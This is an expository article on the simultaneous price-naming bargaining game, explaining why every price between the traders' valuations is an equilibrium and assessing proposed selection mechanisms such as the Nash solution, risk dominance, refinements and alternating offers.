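# Bargaining games in which every price is an equilibrium, and the mechanisms proposed for selecting one

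## The price-naming game and its many equilibria

In the price-naming game, a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same moment, and they trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Any price between their valuations would leave both better off than no sale, but the buyer prefers a lower price and the seller a higher one. Every price in this range is an equilibrium, so the theory does not by itself predict which one they will use. Economists have proposed several mechanisms that might select one.

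### The rules

Suppose a seller owns a lamp that is worth 0 to her and 100 to a buyer, and both know both figures. The buyer writes down a bid, b, and the seller writes down an ask, a. Neither sees the other's number first. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the lamp changes hands. Otherwise the seller keeps it and no money moves. When they trade, the price is

price = k × b + (1 − k) × a,

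where k is a number between 0 and 1 that both know in advance. With k = 1/2 they split the difference, so a bid of 70 and an ask of 50 give a price of 60. The seller then gains 60 and the buyer gains 40. A larger k moves the price towards the bid, which is the better of the two prices for the seller.

Chatterjee and Samuelson proposed the double auction in 1983 as a model of trade between people who each know only their own valuation. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied the same setting with this price formula. The price-naming game is the version in which both traders know both valuations, and economists also call it the complete-information k-double auction. Some authors, including Bertomeu and Cheynel (2005) in *Mixed Equilibria in Simultaneous-Offers Bargaining*, instead set the price randomly, at the bid with probability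 k and the ask with probability 1 − k. The two pricing rules are equivalent for traders who care only about their average money gain.

### Why every price between the valuations is an equilibrium

Agastya (2003), in *Stochastic Stability In A Double Auction*, begins with a version of the game that has only two prices. If they are 40 and 60, and k = 1/2, the gains are as follows, with the seller's first:

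| | Buyer bids 40 | Buyer bids 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller asks 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |
| Seller asks 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |

A best reply is a choice that gives a side the most it can get, given the other side's choice. If the seller asks 60, the buyer's best reply is to bid 60, because a gain of 40 is better than nothing. If he bids 60, her best reply is to ask 60. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would leave the side making it worse off. Both naming 60 is a strict equilibrium, and so is both naming 40. A bid of 60 against an ask of 40 is not an equilibrium, even though the lamp sells and the gains are equal, because the buyer would do better by bidding 40 and the seller would do better by asking 60. If both make these changes at once, the lamp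 doesn't sell.

The same reasoning covers any number of prices. Take any price p above 0 and below 100, take any k strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose that both sides name p. The seller gains p and the buyer gains 100 − p. Four kinds of change are possible, with d standing for any positive amount:

- The buyer bids less than p. His bid no longer covers the ask, and his gain falls from 100 − p to 0.
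- The buyer bids p + d. They still trade, but the price rises to p + kd, so he loses kd.
- The seller asks more than p. They do not trade, and her gain falls from p to 0.
- The seller asks p − d. They still trade, but the price falls to p − (1 − k)d, so she loses (1 − k)d.

Each change hurts the side that makes it, so both sides naming p is a strict equilibrium. The argument doesn't require p to be fair or central, so it holds at 3 and at 97. The game has 99 of these equilibria if the two sides must name whole numbers, and infinitely many if they may name any number. Agastya states the result as a lemma for an evenly spaced grid of prices.

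No other pair of prices that leads to a trade is an equilibrium. When the bid is above the ask, the buyer can lower his bid to the ask and still get the lamp, but pay less. A common price of 0 or 100 is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one, because one side gains nothing from the sale and loses nothing by preventing it. No common price p is a strict equilibrium when k is exactly 1, because the buyer's bid then sets the price and the seller can ask for less than p without receiving less.

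For values of k in between, k does not affect which prices are equilibria, but it does affect how much a side loses by being slightly too generous. A side loses far more by being slightly too greedy. With k = 1/2 and a common price of 60, a seller who asks 59 loses half a unit, while one who asks 61 loses the whole 60. Several of the selection mechanisms rely on this difference.

### Equilibria without a sale

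The game also has equilibria in which the lamp is not sold. Suppose the seller asks 100 or more and the buyer bids 0 or less. The buyer could get the lamp only by bidding at least 100, and the seller could sell it only by asking 0 or less, so neither would gain by changing their own price. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer a sale at any price between 0 and 100. The equilibrium is not strict, because a buyer who faces an ask of 100 gets nothing whether he bids 0 or 50.

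These are the only equilibria without trade. When the bid is below the ask, the buyer can profit by raising his bid to meet any ask below 100, and the seller can profit by lowering the ask to meet any bid above 0.

Authors usually rule out these equilibria by assumption. Bertomeu and Cheynel set aside as degenerate all equilibria in which one side always names the other's valuation. Agastya allows only prices strictly between the valuations, which removes these equilibria because the buyer always gains by accepting an ask of 99. They are harder to remove by introducing small errors. In Van Essen's *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors* (2014), an intermediary misreports each price by a random amount of up to z. The no-trade equilibria survive because no error can produce a worthwhile sale when the seller asks at least 100 + z and the buyer bids −z or less.

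### The same game as a division of a fixed sum

A seller who asks 50 is in effect demanding 50 of the 100 that the sale creates, and a buyer who bids 70 is demanding 30. In general, if the ask is a and the bid is b, the demands are a and 100 − b, which add up to 100 or less exactly when the bid is at least as high as the ask. The price-naming game is therefore a relative of the demand game that Nash introduced in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In that game, each side demands a share and gets it if the two demands are compatible. Otherwise both get nothing. Rasmusen, in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), calls the demand game "Splitting a Pie" and lists 50-50, 70-30, 80-20 and 50.55-49.45 among its equilibria.

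Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, explains why any pair of demands that uses up the whole sum is an equilibrium. A side that asks for less gives something away for no benefit, and a side that asks for more causes a disagreement. The demand game also has a no-trade equilibrium in which both sides demand everything, which Anbarci, Rong and Roy call the chilling-effect equilibrium in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*.

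The two games differ in what happens when the demands add up to less than the whole. A bid of 70 and an ask of 50 leave 20 unclaimed. In Nash's game that 20 is lost. Van Essen's buyer and seller also lose it, because the buyer pays his bid and the seller receives only her ask. The price formula, price = a + k(b − a), instead divides the 20 between them, and k is the seller's share. Another possibility is to divide the whole 100 in proportion to the two demands.

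The table applies each rule to a bid of 70 and an ask of 50. Its last two columns show what each side would lose by conceding 10 from a common price of 60.

| Sharing rule | Seller and buyer get | Seller's loss from asking 50 | Buyer's loss from bidding 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take what you bid | 50, 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Split the difference (k = 1/2) | 60, 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted average, k = 0.8 | 66, 34 | 2 | 8 |
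| Proportional to demands | 62.5, 37.5 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

All these losses are positive, and a side that demands too much still gets nothing, so every common price between the valuations remains a strict equilibrium under every rule in the table. The rules differ in the size of the losses. Proportional sharing makes the loss from a concession smaller for the side that already has the larger share, and a high k makes it small for the seller whatever her share.

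A more drastic step is to change what happens when the demands add up to more than the whole. Rasmusen mentions a rule by Anbarci under which the sides still divide the pie in that case, but the side with the larger demand has its share cut the most. A side that asks for too much no longer loses everything, so the proof above, which depends on that loss, no longer applies.

Another difference is that in Nash's full game the two sides first announce what each will do if they fail to agree, whereas in the price-naming game failure to agree always means no sale and no gain for either.

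### An old indeterminacy

The idea that two isolated traders have no determinate price was familiar long before game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) defined a settlement as a contract that the parties would not all agree to change, and called contract indeterminate when there is an indefinite number of final settlements. In his example, Robinson Crusoe hires Friday, and they bargain over a wage and an amount of labour. Most combinations of the two could be improved for both men. The combinations that could not form a line, which he called the contract curve. At one end Friday would as soon work alone, at the other end Crusoe would, and any move along the curve benefits one man at the other's expense. Price bargaining fits another case Edgeworth considered, in which the parties bargain over a single quantity and every value between their favourite ones is a resting point.

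Edgeworth concluded that "Contract without competition is indeterminate". He thought this indeterminacy had bad effects, namely deadlock and a tendency towards dissimulation and haggling, and that more traders would remedy it. If a second buyer and a second seller of the same kind enter, the most one-sided settlements no longer hold, because someone on the losing side can do better by recontracting with the others. As the numbers on both sides grow without limit, the range of possible settlements shrinks to a single point. The price-naming game has only one trader on each side, so competition does not narrow its range of equilibria.

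Edgeworth's settlements differ slightly from Nash equilibria. A settlement is an outcome that the two parties would not agree to change, whereas a Nash equilibrium is one that neither party would change alone. The no-trade pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a settlement. The efficient equilibria are also settlements, and Crawford describes these equilibria of the demand game as the utility counterpart of the contract curve.

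According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, economists for decades explained the outcome of bargaining by a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, attributed the outcome to psychological properties of the players that they did not model. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, instead assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes. He looked for a single answer that depends only on their preferences, including their preferences about risk.

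### Utility and risk aversion

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a person prefers outcomes with higher numbers. In the version Nash used, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. A person's preferences among gambles then determine the function except for its zero point and its unit. Nash set the utility of no deal to 0 for both sides, which leaves only the unit free.

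From here on the buyer's valuation is 1 instead of 100, so a price of 0.6 corresponds to 60 in the lamp example. A person is risk-neutral if utility rises in proportion to money, and risk-averse if each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a buyer's utility from a gain of g is √g. A coin toss between gaining 1 and gaining 0 then gives him an expected utility of 1/2, the same as a certain gain of 0.25, since √0.25 = 0.5. He would therefore accept a sure 0.25 in place of a gamble that pays 0.5 on average.

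Risk aversion does not remove any of the equilibria. The proof depends only on which outcomes are better or worse, and a risk-averse buyer still prefers a low price to a high one and a high one to no lamp. The equilibria also remain when chance sets the price, because bidding above the ask only adds the possibility of a higher price.

### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

In his 1950 paper, Nash set conditions on the outcome of bargaining without modeling the bargaining itself. He considered the set of all pairs of utilities that two people could reach, including by drawing lots between bargains, and imposed four conditions on the pair they should expect. This solution must be efficient, so that no other available pair is better for both. If the set is symmetric between them, the solution must give them equal utilities. Removing other pairs from the set must not change the solution.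 The solution must also not depend on the units used to measure either person's utility.

The only rule that satisfies all of these is to choose the pair that maximises the product of the two utility gains over no deal. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that the pair with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available pair can then have a sum above 2, because some mixture of that pair with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric one whose edge is the line where utilities add up to 2. In the larger set, symmetry and efficiency force the solution to be (1, 1). Removing the extra pairs leaves (1, 1) available, so it is the solution of the original set too.

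In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the utility scales Nash made up for them. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap of their goods gives a higher product.

For two risk-neutral traders the product is p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. If the buyer has the square-root utility, the product becomes p × √(1 − p). Setting its rate of change to zero gives 2(1 − p) = p, so the risk-averse buyer pays p = 2/3 and keeps 1/3. A sale at a known price involves no gamble, so his attitude to risk can matter only through the possibility of no sale, which he fears more than the seller does.

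The weighted Nash solution raises each side's gain to a power before multiplying. With weight θ on the seller and 1 − θ on the buyer, two risk-neutral traders agree on p = θ. A weight of 2/3 gives the same price as the buyer's risk aversion did, so the price alone does not show whether unequal weights or risk aversion produced it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) derives another unique solution from a different set of four axioms. The solution is the efficient bargain that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In the lamp sale, the most either side could get is the whole surplus, which has a utility of 1 for both. With the square-root buyer, the solution requires p = √(1 − p), or p² = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.618. The buyer's risk aversion raises the price here too, but by less than under Nash's solution.

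The two solutions can also differ when prices that neither would select are ruled out. Suppose both traders are risk-neutral and a law forbids prices above 0.7. The Nash price stays at 0.5, since that price is still legal. But the seller's best possible outcome has fallen to 0.7, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky price solves p/0.7 = 1 − p and drops to 0.412.

| Case | Nash price | Kalai-Smorodinsky price |
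|---|---|---|
| Both risk-neutral | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Buyer with square-root utility | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| Both risk-neutral, no price above 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.412 |

Crawford remarks that Nash was not clear about whether his solution was a prediction or a recommendation. As a prediction for the price-naming game, it needs a further argument, because 0.667 and 0.618 are each only one of many strict equilibria. Nash saw this need, and in the RAND Corporation's version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950) he set out two routes to a solution, one through axioms and one through a model of the negotiation itself. That model was the demand game. To get a single answer from it, he blurred the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands and took the limit as the blur shrank to zero.

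## Why rational choice does not fix the price

Nash got a single answer from the demand game only by altering it. In the original game, two fully rational traders can't work out a price, even though each knows both valuations and knows that the other reasons well. Each trader's best price depends on the price they expect from the other side, and rationality puts almost no limit on that expectation.

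### Rationalizable prices

A rational trader has some belief about the other side's price, which may assign probability to several prices, and names a price that gives the highest average gain under that belief. Suppose both traders are rational in this sense and this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which choices these assumptions allow and called them rationalizable.

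A buyer's bid is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the seller's ask. That belief may treat as possible only asks that are themselves best replies to some belief the seller could hold about the bid. The seller's belief must meet the same condition, and so on at every level.

A buyer who is certain that the seller will ask 0.3 does best to bid 0.3. He can be certain because he thinks she is certain that he will bid 0.3, and she can be certain because she thinks he expects an ask of 0.3. Every choice in this chain is a best reply, so the chain is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. The same reasoning applies to every price between the valuations, including 0.03 and 0.97, because the best reply to any such price is to name it too. Every such price is therefore rationalizable for both traders. Bernheim argues that rationality alone gives no ground for discarding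 any rationalizable choice.

These assumptions don't guarantee a sale either. The buyer may bid 0.3 because he expects an ask of 0.3, while the seller asks 0.7 because she expects a bid of 0.7. Both reason correctly from false beliefs, and the seller keeps the lamp. Pearce observed more generally that rationalizable choices need not form a Nash equilibrium.

### The regress

The online discussion *Econ/Game theory question* concerns a landowner who needs a right of way across a neighbour's land. The right is worth $500,000 to him and would cost the neighbour $10 to grant, and both know this. Some participants answered $250,005, the midpoint. Others thought that theory gives no answer, or treated the case as a game in which one side makes a final offer. The questioner saw a problem with any offer. If the landowner offers $10,000, the neighbour can refuse because the landowner would pay $11,000.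 But the landowner knows the neighbour would accept less, so he has no reason to offer that much.

In the price-naming game, the best bid equals the ask the buyer expects, and the best ask equals the bid the seller expects. If each trader expects correctly, the two conditions combine into p = p, which is true of every price. Similar circular reasoning can give a definite result in other games. If each player did best by naming half of the other's number, the conditions would combine into x = x/4, which only 0 satisfies.

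Nash argued that if there is a single rational prediction, and the players can deduce it and use it, then it must be a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise someone who knew the prediction would depart from it. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, points out the difficulty with this argument when a game has many equilibria. Nash assumes a unique prediction and gives no reason to think that one exists.

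Artemov (2013) proves in *On definitive solutions of strategic games* that if a game has more than one Nash equilibrium, the players cannot deduce what to play from its rules and common knowledge of rationality. The theorem covers finite games in which the players choose without randomising and payoffs only rank the outcomes. If the players in the game with only two prices, 0.4 and 0.6, could deduce that both will name 0.4, the rules would exclude 0.6. But there is a consistent description of the game in which both name 0.6, both know this, and both are rational, so the rules don't exclude 0.6 and the players cannot make that deduction.

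A stronger definition of rationality can produce a unique price, but that price can be any of the equilibria, depending on the definition. Artemov shows this with definitions that count players as rational only when they play one chosen equilibrium. Under one such definition the players can deduce a price of 0.4, and under another they can deduce 0.6. Artemov offers these definitions as a technical device, not as a serious account of rationality. Anyone who derives a price from a stronger definition of rationality therefore has to defend that definition on other grounds.

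### Dominance and refinements

A common way to simplify a game is to remove choices a player has no reason to make. One price strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other side names, and weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Suppose the traders must name multiples of 0.01 from 0 to 1, and k is strictly between 0 and 1. Then no price is strictly dominated, because the buyer gains 0 from every bid if the ask is 1, and the seller gains 0 from every ask if the bid is 0.

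Weak dominance removes a few prices:

1. A bid of 0.99 is never worse than a bid of 1 and is better against any ask of 0.99 or less, so the bid of 1 goes. An ask of 0 goes for the same reason.
2. With no ask of 0 left, a bid of 0 can never buy the lamp. With no bid of 1 left, an ask of 1 can never sell it. Both of these go too.

The procedure then stops. Each price from 0.01 to 0.99 is the only best reply to the same price from the other side, so no other price can dominate it. Two rounds have removed the no-trade equilibrium and the two extreme prices, and 99 equilibria remain.

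Even these removals go beyond rationality in Bernheim's sense, because a buyer who is completely certain that the seller will ask 1 loses nothing by bidding 1. Bernheim says such choices strike us as wrong because nobody is likely to be so certain, not because they are inconsistent.

Repeatedly removing strictly dominated demands does settle some bargaining games with different rules. Anbarci modified the game of dividing a dollar so that this process leads to an equal split. *An implementation of the Nash bargaining solution by iterated strict dominance* (2020) extends the mechanism to general demand games, where it leads to the Nash solution. In both cases the price depends on the modified rules.

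Economists have also proposed refinements, which are stricter definitions of equilibrium. Many are meant to exclude equilibria that depend on threats no rational player would carry out. The best known is Selten's trembling-hand perfection, which requires each player's choice to remain a best reply when the other player has a tiny chance of making any other choice by mistake.

Suppose k = 1/2 and the seller means to ask 0.60, but one time in a hundred she names a random multiple of 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.99. If the buyer bids 0.61 instead of 0.60, he pays 0.005 more in almost every sale and gains a sale only when she asks exactly 0.61, which happens about once in 10,000 times. On average he loses 0.00494, compared with 0.005 if she made no mistakes. If he bids 0.59, he loses the sale almost every time, so he should still bid 0.60. The same is true at all 99 common prices, because a player who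 changes price loses a definite amount when the other makes no mistake, and a small enough chance of error cannot make up for that loss. Trembling-hand perfection therefore keeps every strict equilibrium.

Trembling-hand perfection even keeps the equilibrium in which the buyer bids 0 and the seller asks 1, if the rules allow those prices, because its definition lets us choose which mistakes are most likely. If the buyer's rare mistakes are mostly bids of 1, the seller's best ask is 1, and if the seller's are mostly asks of 0, the buyer's best bid is 0. Nash's blurred game has a different effect because a slightly greedier demand there only slightly raises the risk of losing the sale, whereas with rare mistakes it almost always loses the sale.

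### Efficiency and symmetry

In some games with several equilibria, one is better for everyone. Radzvilas (2016), in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, discusses the Hi-Lo game, in which two players each choose Hi or Lo. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. More than 90 percent of choices in experiments are Hi. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't exclude Lo, since Lo is the best reply to Lo, but the players at least agree on which equilibrium they prefer.

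The buyer and seller do not agree on which price is best. Every common price divides the whole surplus between them, so any change in price that helps one hurts the other. Efficiency rules out a failed sale and, in Nash's game, a bid above the ask, but it does not distinguish a price of 0.1 from a price of 0.9. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay about conflict between AI systems, distinguishes problems in which everyone prefers the same efficient outcome from problems in which each side insists on a different one. It argues that methods for solving the first kind do not solve the second.

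Symmetry seems more promising. If both traders are in the same position and reason the same way, they should demand equal amounts. The only equal demands that use up the whole surplus are 1/2 each, so the price should be 0.5.

This argument works only if the traders' positions match in every relevant respect, including their utilities. If the buyer has the square-root utility from the previous section, exchanging the two traders changes the game, so we can no longer infer that they should demand equal amounts of money. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both treat symmetric traders equally, but they select different prices in this case.

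Binmore's *Social Contract II* (1988) gives a version of Nash's theorem without symmetry. It replaces efficiency with the requirement that both sides gain from the deal, and keeps Nash's other two conditions. All weighted Nash solutions, and no others, satisfy these conditions, so two risk-neutral traders could still agree on any price between 0 and 1. The price is fixed at 0.5 only when symmetry is added, which makes the weights equal.

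Even when the game is symmetric, the argument assumes that the traders will treat it symmetrically. In the game with only the prices 0.4 and 0.6, no pair of equal demands is an equilibrium. Requiring symmetry would exclude both strict equilibria and leave only one in which the traders choose at random. The essay on AI conflict raises a related difficulty. A commitment to make a fair demand prevents conflict only if the other side makes a compatible one, and two able reasoners may share a general theory of decision but model the problem differently. Equal splits are conspicuous, which may help people coordinate on them, but rationality does not require traders to choose a conspicuous price.

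### Risk dominance

Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, does select a price. To compare two equilibria, we calculate for each one what each player would lose by switching alone to their strategy in the other, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other.

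Suppose the traders play Nash's demand game and are considering prices of 0.6 and 0.3. The table gives the seller's gain first.

| | Buyer demands 0.4 | Buyer demands 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller demands 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| Seller demands 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |

At a price of 0.6, the seller would lose 0.3 by switching alone to 0.3 and the buyer would lose 0.4, so the product of their losses is 0.12. At 0.3, each would lose 0.3 by switching alone to 0.6, so the product is 0.09. The price of 0.6 therefore risk-dominates 0.3.

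The Nash products of the two divisions are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Their difference is 0.03, the same as the difference between 0.12 and 0.09, and this is no coincidence. Let s and b be the seller's and buyer's utilities at the higher price, and let s′ and b′ be their utilities at the lower price, with no deal worth 0 to both. At the higher price, the seller loses s − s′ by conceding and the buyer loses b by demanding too much. At the lower price, the seller loses s′ by demanding too much and the buyer loses b′ − b by conceding. The difference between the two products is

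(s − s′)b − s′(b′ − b) = sb − s′b′.

The right-hand side is the difference between the two Nash products. The division with the largest Nash product therefore risk-dominates every other division. That division is the equal split when both traders are risk-neutral, and a price of 2/3 when the buyer has square-root utility.

Harsanyi and Selten proved this for a simpler game in which the two sides get nothing unless their demands add up to exactly the whole. *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (Kamijo, 2023) extends the result to Nash's game. It also shows that the result holds for almost any utility functions, and when the traders may make any demand, not only the two under comparison. In other games, risk dominance can run in a circle, with A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A. That cannot happen here, because a single number determines each division's rank.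 In the price-naming game, k also affects the comparison, because the formula for the price changes what a side loses by conceding.

### Whether risk dominance follows from rationality

The product of losses comes from a particular assumption about beliefs. The seller does not know whether the buyer will demand 0.4 or 0.7. She supposes that he assigns some probability q to her demanding 0.6, and that every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. He can get 0.4 for certain by demanding it, or 0.7 with probability 1 − q, so he will demand 0.4 if q is above 3/7. She therefore thinks he will demand 0.4 with probability 4/7. Demanding 0.6 then gives her 0.343 on average, more than the 0.3 she could get for certain. The buyer reasons the same way about her and expects 0.35 on average from demanding 0.7, less than the 0.4 he could get for certain. So both settle on a price of 0.6.

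The assumption that every q is equally likely does not follow from rationality. Suppose the price can be 0.6 or 0.5. If every q is equally likely, the seller thinks the buyer will accept 0.4 with probability 0.8. Demanding 0.6 would give her 0.48 on average, so she demands 0.5, and the buyer does too. Now suppose each trader thinks the other leans towards expecting 0.6, so that the probability the other assigns to 0.6 averages 2/3, with higher values proportionally more likely. The seller now thinks the buyer will accept 0.4 with probability 0.96, so she demands 0.6, which gives her 0.576 on average. The buyer would get only 0.347 on average by holding out for 0.5, so he accepts 0.4. Both traders maximise their expected gains in each case, but the price is 0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

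Harsanyi and Selten could reply that a trader with no information about the other's beliefs should not lean either way. This is a reasonable principle for choosing a starting belief, but best reply does not imply it. The reply also depends on applying the principle to q, when one could instead treat all the other side's possible demands as equally likely.

For cases that the simple comparison cannot decide, they proposed a tracing procedure, which follows how the players' choices would change as they move from their initial beliefs towards an equilibrium. They argue more broadly that game theory should prescribe what rational players do, which it can do only by selecting one equilibrium in each game. If everyone knows and accepts their theory, nobody gains by departing from it. But the same is true of a theory that selects a price of 0.03, since that is also a strict equilibrium, so stability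 alone is not a reason to prefer their theory.

*Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) compares several rival theories of selection: Harsanyi and Selten's, one by Güth and Kalkofen, another by Güth, and an approach based on uncertainty about payoffs. Bernheim had already argued that any technique that always picked a unique equilibrium would be a hypothesis about psychology. It would predict behaviour only if real people already found the same features of a game salient. Kamijo notes that risk dominance has helped to explain experimental results, which is the kind of support such a hypothesis needs.

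### Principles of rational bargaining

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to find principles of rational bargaining that apply in any context, as the principle of maximising expected utility does for individual choice. According to Binmore, Gauthier imagines that each side first claims the most it could get and then makes a concession. The size of a concession is the fraction of the possible gain that the side gives up:

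relative concession = (claim − result) / (claim − value of no deal).

Gauthier argues that rational bargainers make the larger of their two relative concessions as small as possible. In the lamp sale, each side claims the full gain of 1. At a price p, the seller's relative concession is 1 − p and a risk-neutral buyer's is p, so the larger one is smallest at p = 0.5. With the square-root buyer, the two concessions are equal at 0.618, which is also the price Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives. His solution and theirs always agree when there are only two bargainers.

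Gauthier's justification is that no rational person can expect another to make a concession that he would not make himself. Binmore objects that a "concession" in Gauthier's formula is a fraction of a gain, while the justification treats two concessions as equal if they are equally hard for rational people to make. Gauthier does not show that equal fractions are equally hard to concede. Binmore also sees no role for the claims, because each side already knows what the other will claim. Without the claims, the concessions amount to demands in Nash's game, which has the same multiple equilibria as before.

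Binmore thinks that no context-free principles of rational bargaining exist, and that the problem is indeterminate until we specify how people negotiate. Different procedures lead to different solutions. A demand game with slight uncertainty leads to the Nash solution, while a game by Moulin leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In Moulin's game, the players bid probabilities, and the higher bidder proposes a deal that takes effect with the probability they bid. Binmore finds these rules artificial because it is unclear who would enforce them. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf also argues that the logic of rational choice yields no principle of division.

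Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater more recently proposed that people ask what they would agree to if they could bargain openly, and then do their part of that agreement. They call this virtual bargaining, and they predict the agreement with the largest Nash product. Radzvilas objects that this requires a single outcome to serve as the result of disagreement, which many games with several equilibria lack. The objection is weaker for the price-naming game, where the obvious candidate is no sale. But the proposal assumes that open bargaining would lead to the Nash solution, when the outcome of bargaining is the question. Misyak and Chater offer it as a theory of how people actually reason, so experiments can support it even if it doesn't follow from rationality.

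### Alternating offers

Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model gives a unique price without any of these principles, but it is a different game. The seller and buyer take turns proposing a price, starting with the seller, until one accepts the other's offer. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal.

Suppose both multiply the value of a deal by δ, a number slightly below 1, for each round they wait. Let p be the price the seller proposes and q the price the buyer proposes. The seller offers the buyer just enough to make him accept, which means that 1 − p = δ(1 − q). The buyer does the same, so q = δp. Together these give

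p = 1 / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9 the seller proposes 0.526, and with δ = 0.99 she proposes 0.5025. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the price approaches 0.5. If the buyer loses 2 percent per round and the seller 1 percent, the price is about 0.67. In general, the limit is a weighted Nash solution that gives the more patient side the larger weight.

Rubinstein reaches this result with subgame perfection, which requires the players' plans to be best replies from every point in the game onwards, including points they do not expect to reach. This rules out empty threats. A buyer may threaten to refuse anything above 0.3, but he will accept an offer of 0.5 if refusing would bring him a worse deal later. The price-naming game has no later point at which he could reconsider, so subgame perfection rules out none of its equilibria.

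The order of moves can matter even more. If the seller makes one offer that the buyer can only accept or reject, the same reasoning gives her the whole surplus. If the buyer makes the only offer, he gets it all. The traders are equally rational in all of these games, yet the price ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the rules. Binmore prefers Rubinstein's game because, when offers follow each other quickly, neither side has much reason to break the rules. That is a good reason to use it to model open haggling, but it does not determine which price to choose when two people must each write down one.

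### Private valuations

Real traders seldom know each other's valuations exactly, and this uncertainty might narrow the range of equilibria. In the standard case, each trader knows only their own valuation, and each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. A strategy is now a rule that gives a price for each valuation the trader could have.

For any price p between 0 and 1, the following strategies form an equilibrium. A buyer who values the lamp at p or more bids p, and any other buyer bids 0. A seller who values it at p or less asks p, and any other seller asks 1. If the buyer values the lamp at more than p, a lower bid loses the sale and a higher one only raises the price. If he values it at less than p, he could buy it only at a loss. The same reasoning applies to the seller. The game therefore still has a continuum of equilibria, one for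 each p.

The double auction also has equilibria in which the price varies with the valuations. When the price is halfway between the bid and the ask (k = 1/2), Chatterjee and Samuelson found one in which a buyer with valuation v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with valuation c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. They trade whenever v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

| Equilibrium | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
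|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| Single price of 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Single price of 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.032 | 0.074 |
| Chatterjee and Samuelson's | 0.281 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

With private information, these equilibria differ in their total gains, so efficiency gives some guidance in choosing among them. Both sides do better on average in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium than at a single price of 0.5. But they still disagree over which equilibrium to play. Before learning their valuations, the buyer would prefer a single price of 0.3 and the seller would prefer 0.7.

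## Mixed equilibria and why they do not help

In nearly all the equilibria so far, neither trader chooses at random. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one trader does, for example by rolling a die to decide between a high bid and a low one. The probabilities are fixed, and neither trader can raise its average gain by changing only its own strategy.

Mixing can treat the two sides alike without making either give in, but it does not settle their disagreement over price. In the game with only the prices 0.4 and 0.6, the mixed equilibrium was the only symmetric one. With more prices, there are far more mixed equilibria than pure ones. Some sales are lost in every mixed equilibrium, and the traders disagree about which one to play.

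### Two prices

Suppose both valuations are known, k = 1/2, and each side names either 0.3 or 0.7. The table gives the buyer's gain.

| | Seller asks 0.3 | Seller asks 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer bids 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Buyer bids 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

A bid of 0.7 is the buyer's conciliatory choice, since it always buys the lamp. A bid of 0.3 holds out for a better price and risks losing the sale. Let r be the probability that the seller makes her own conciliatory choice and asks 0.3. The buyer will randomise only if both bids give him the same average gain:

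0.5r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.7r,

which gives r = 0.6. If she asked 0.3 more often than that, he would always hold out, and if she asked it less often, he would always concede. The seller faces the same problem in reverse, so the buyer must bid 0.7 with probability 0.6.

Both sides hold out 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and then there is no sale. Both concede 36% of the time and trade at 0.5. In the remaining 48%, only one side concedes, and the price is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Each side's expected gain is 0.42, compared with the 0.5 it would get if both named the midpoint.

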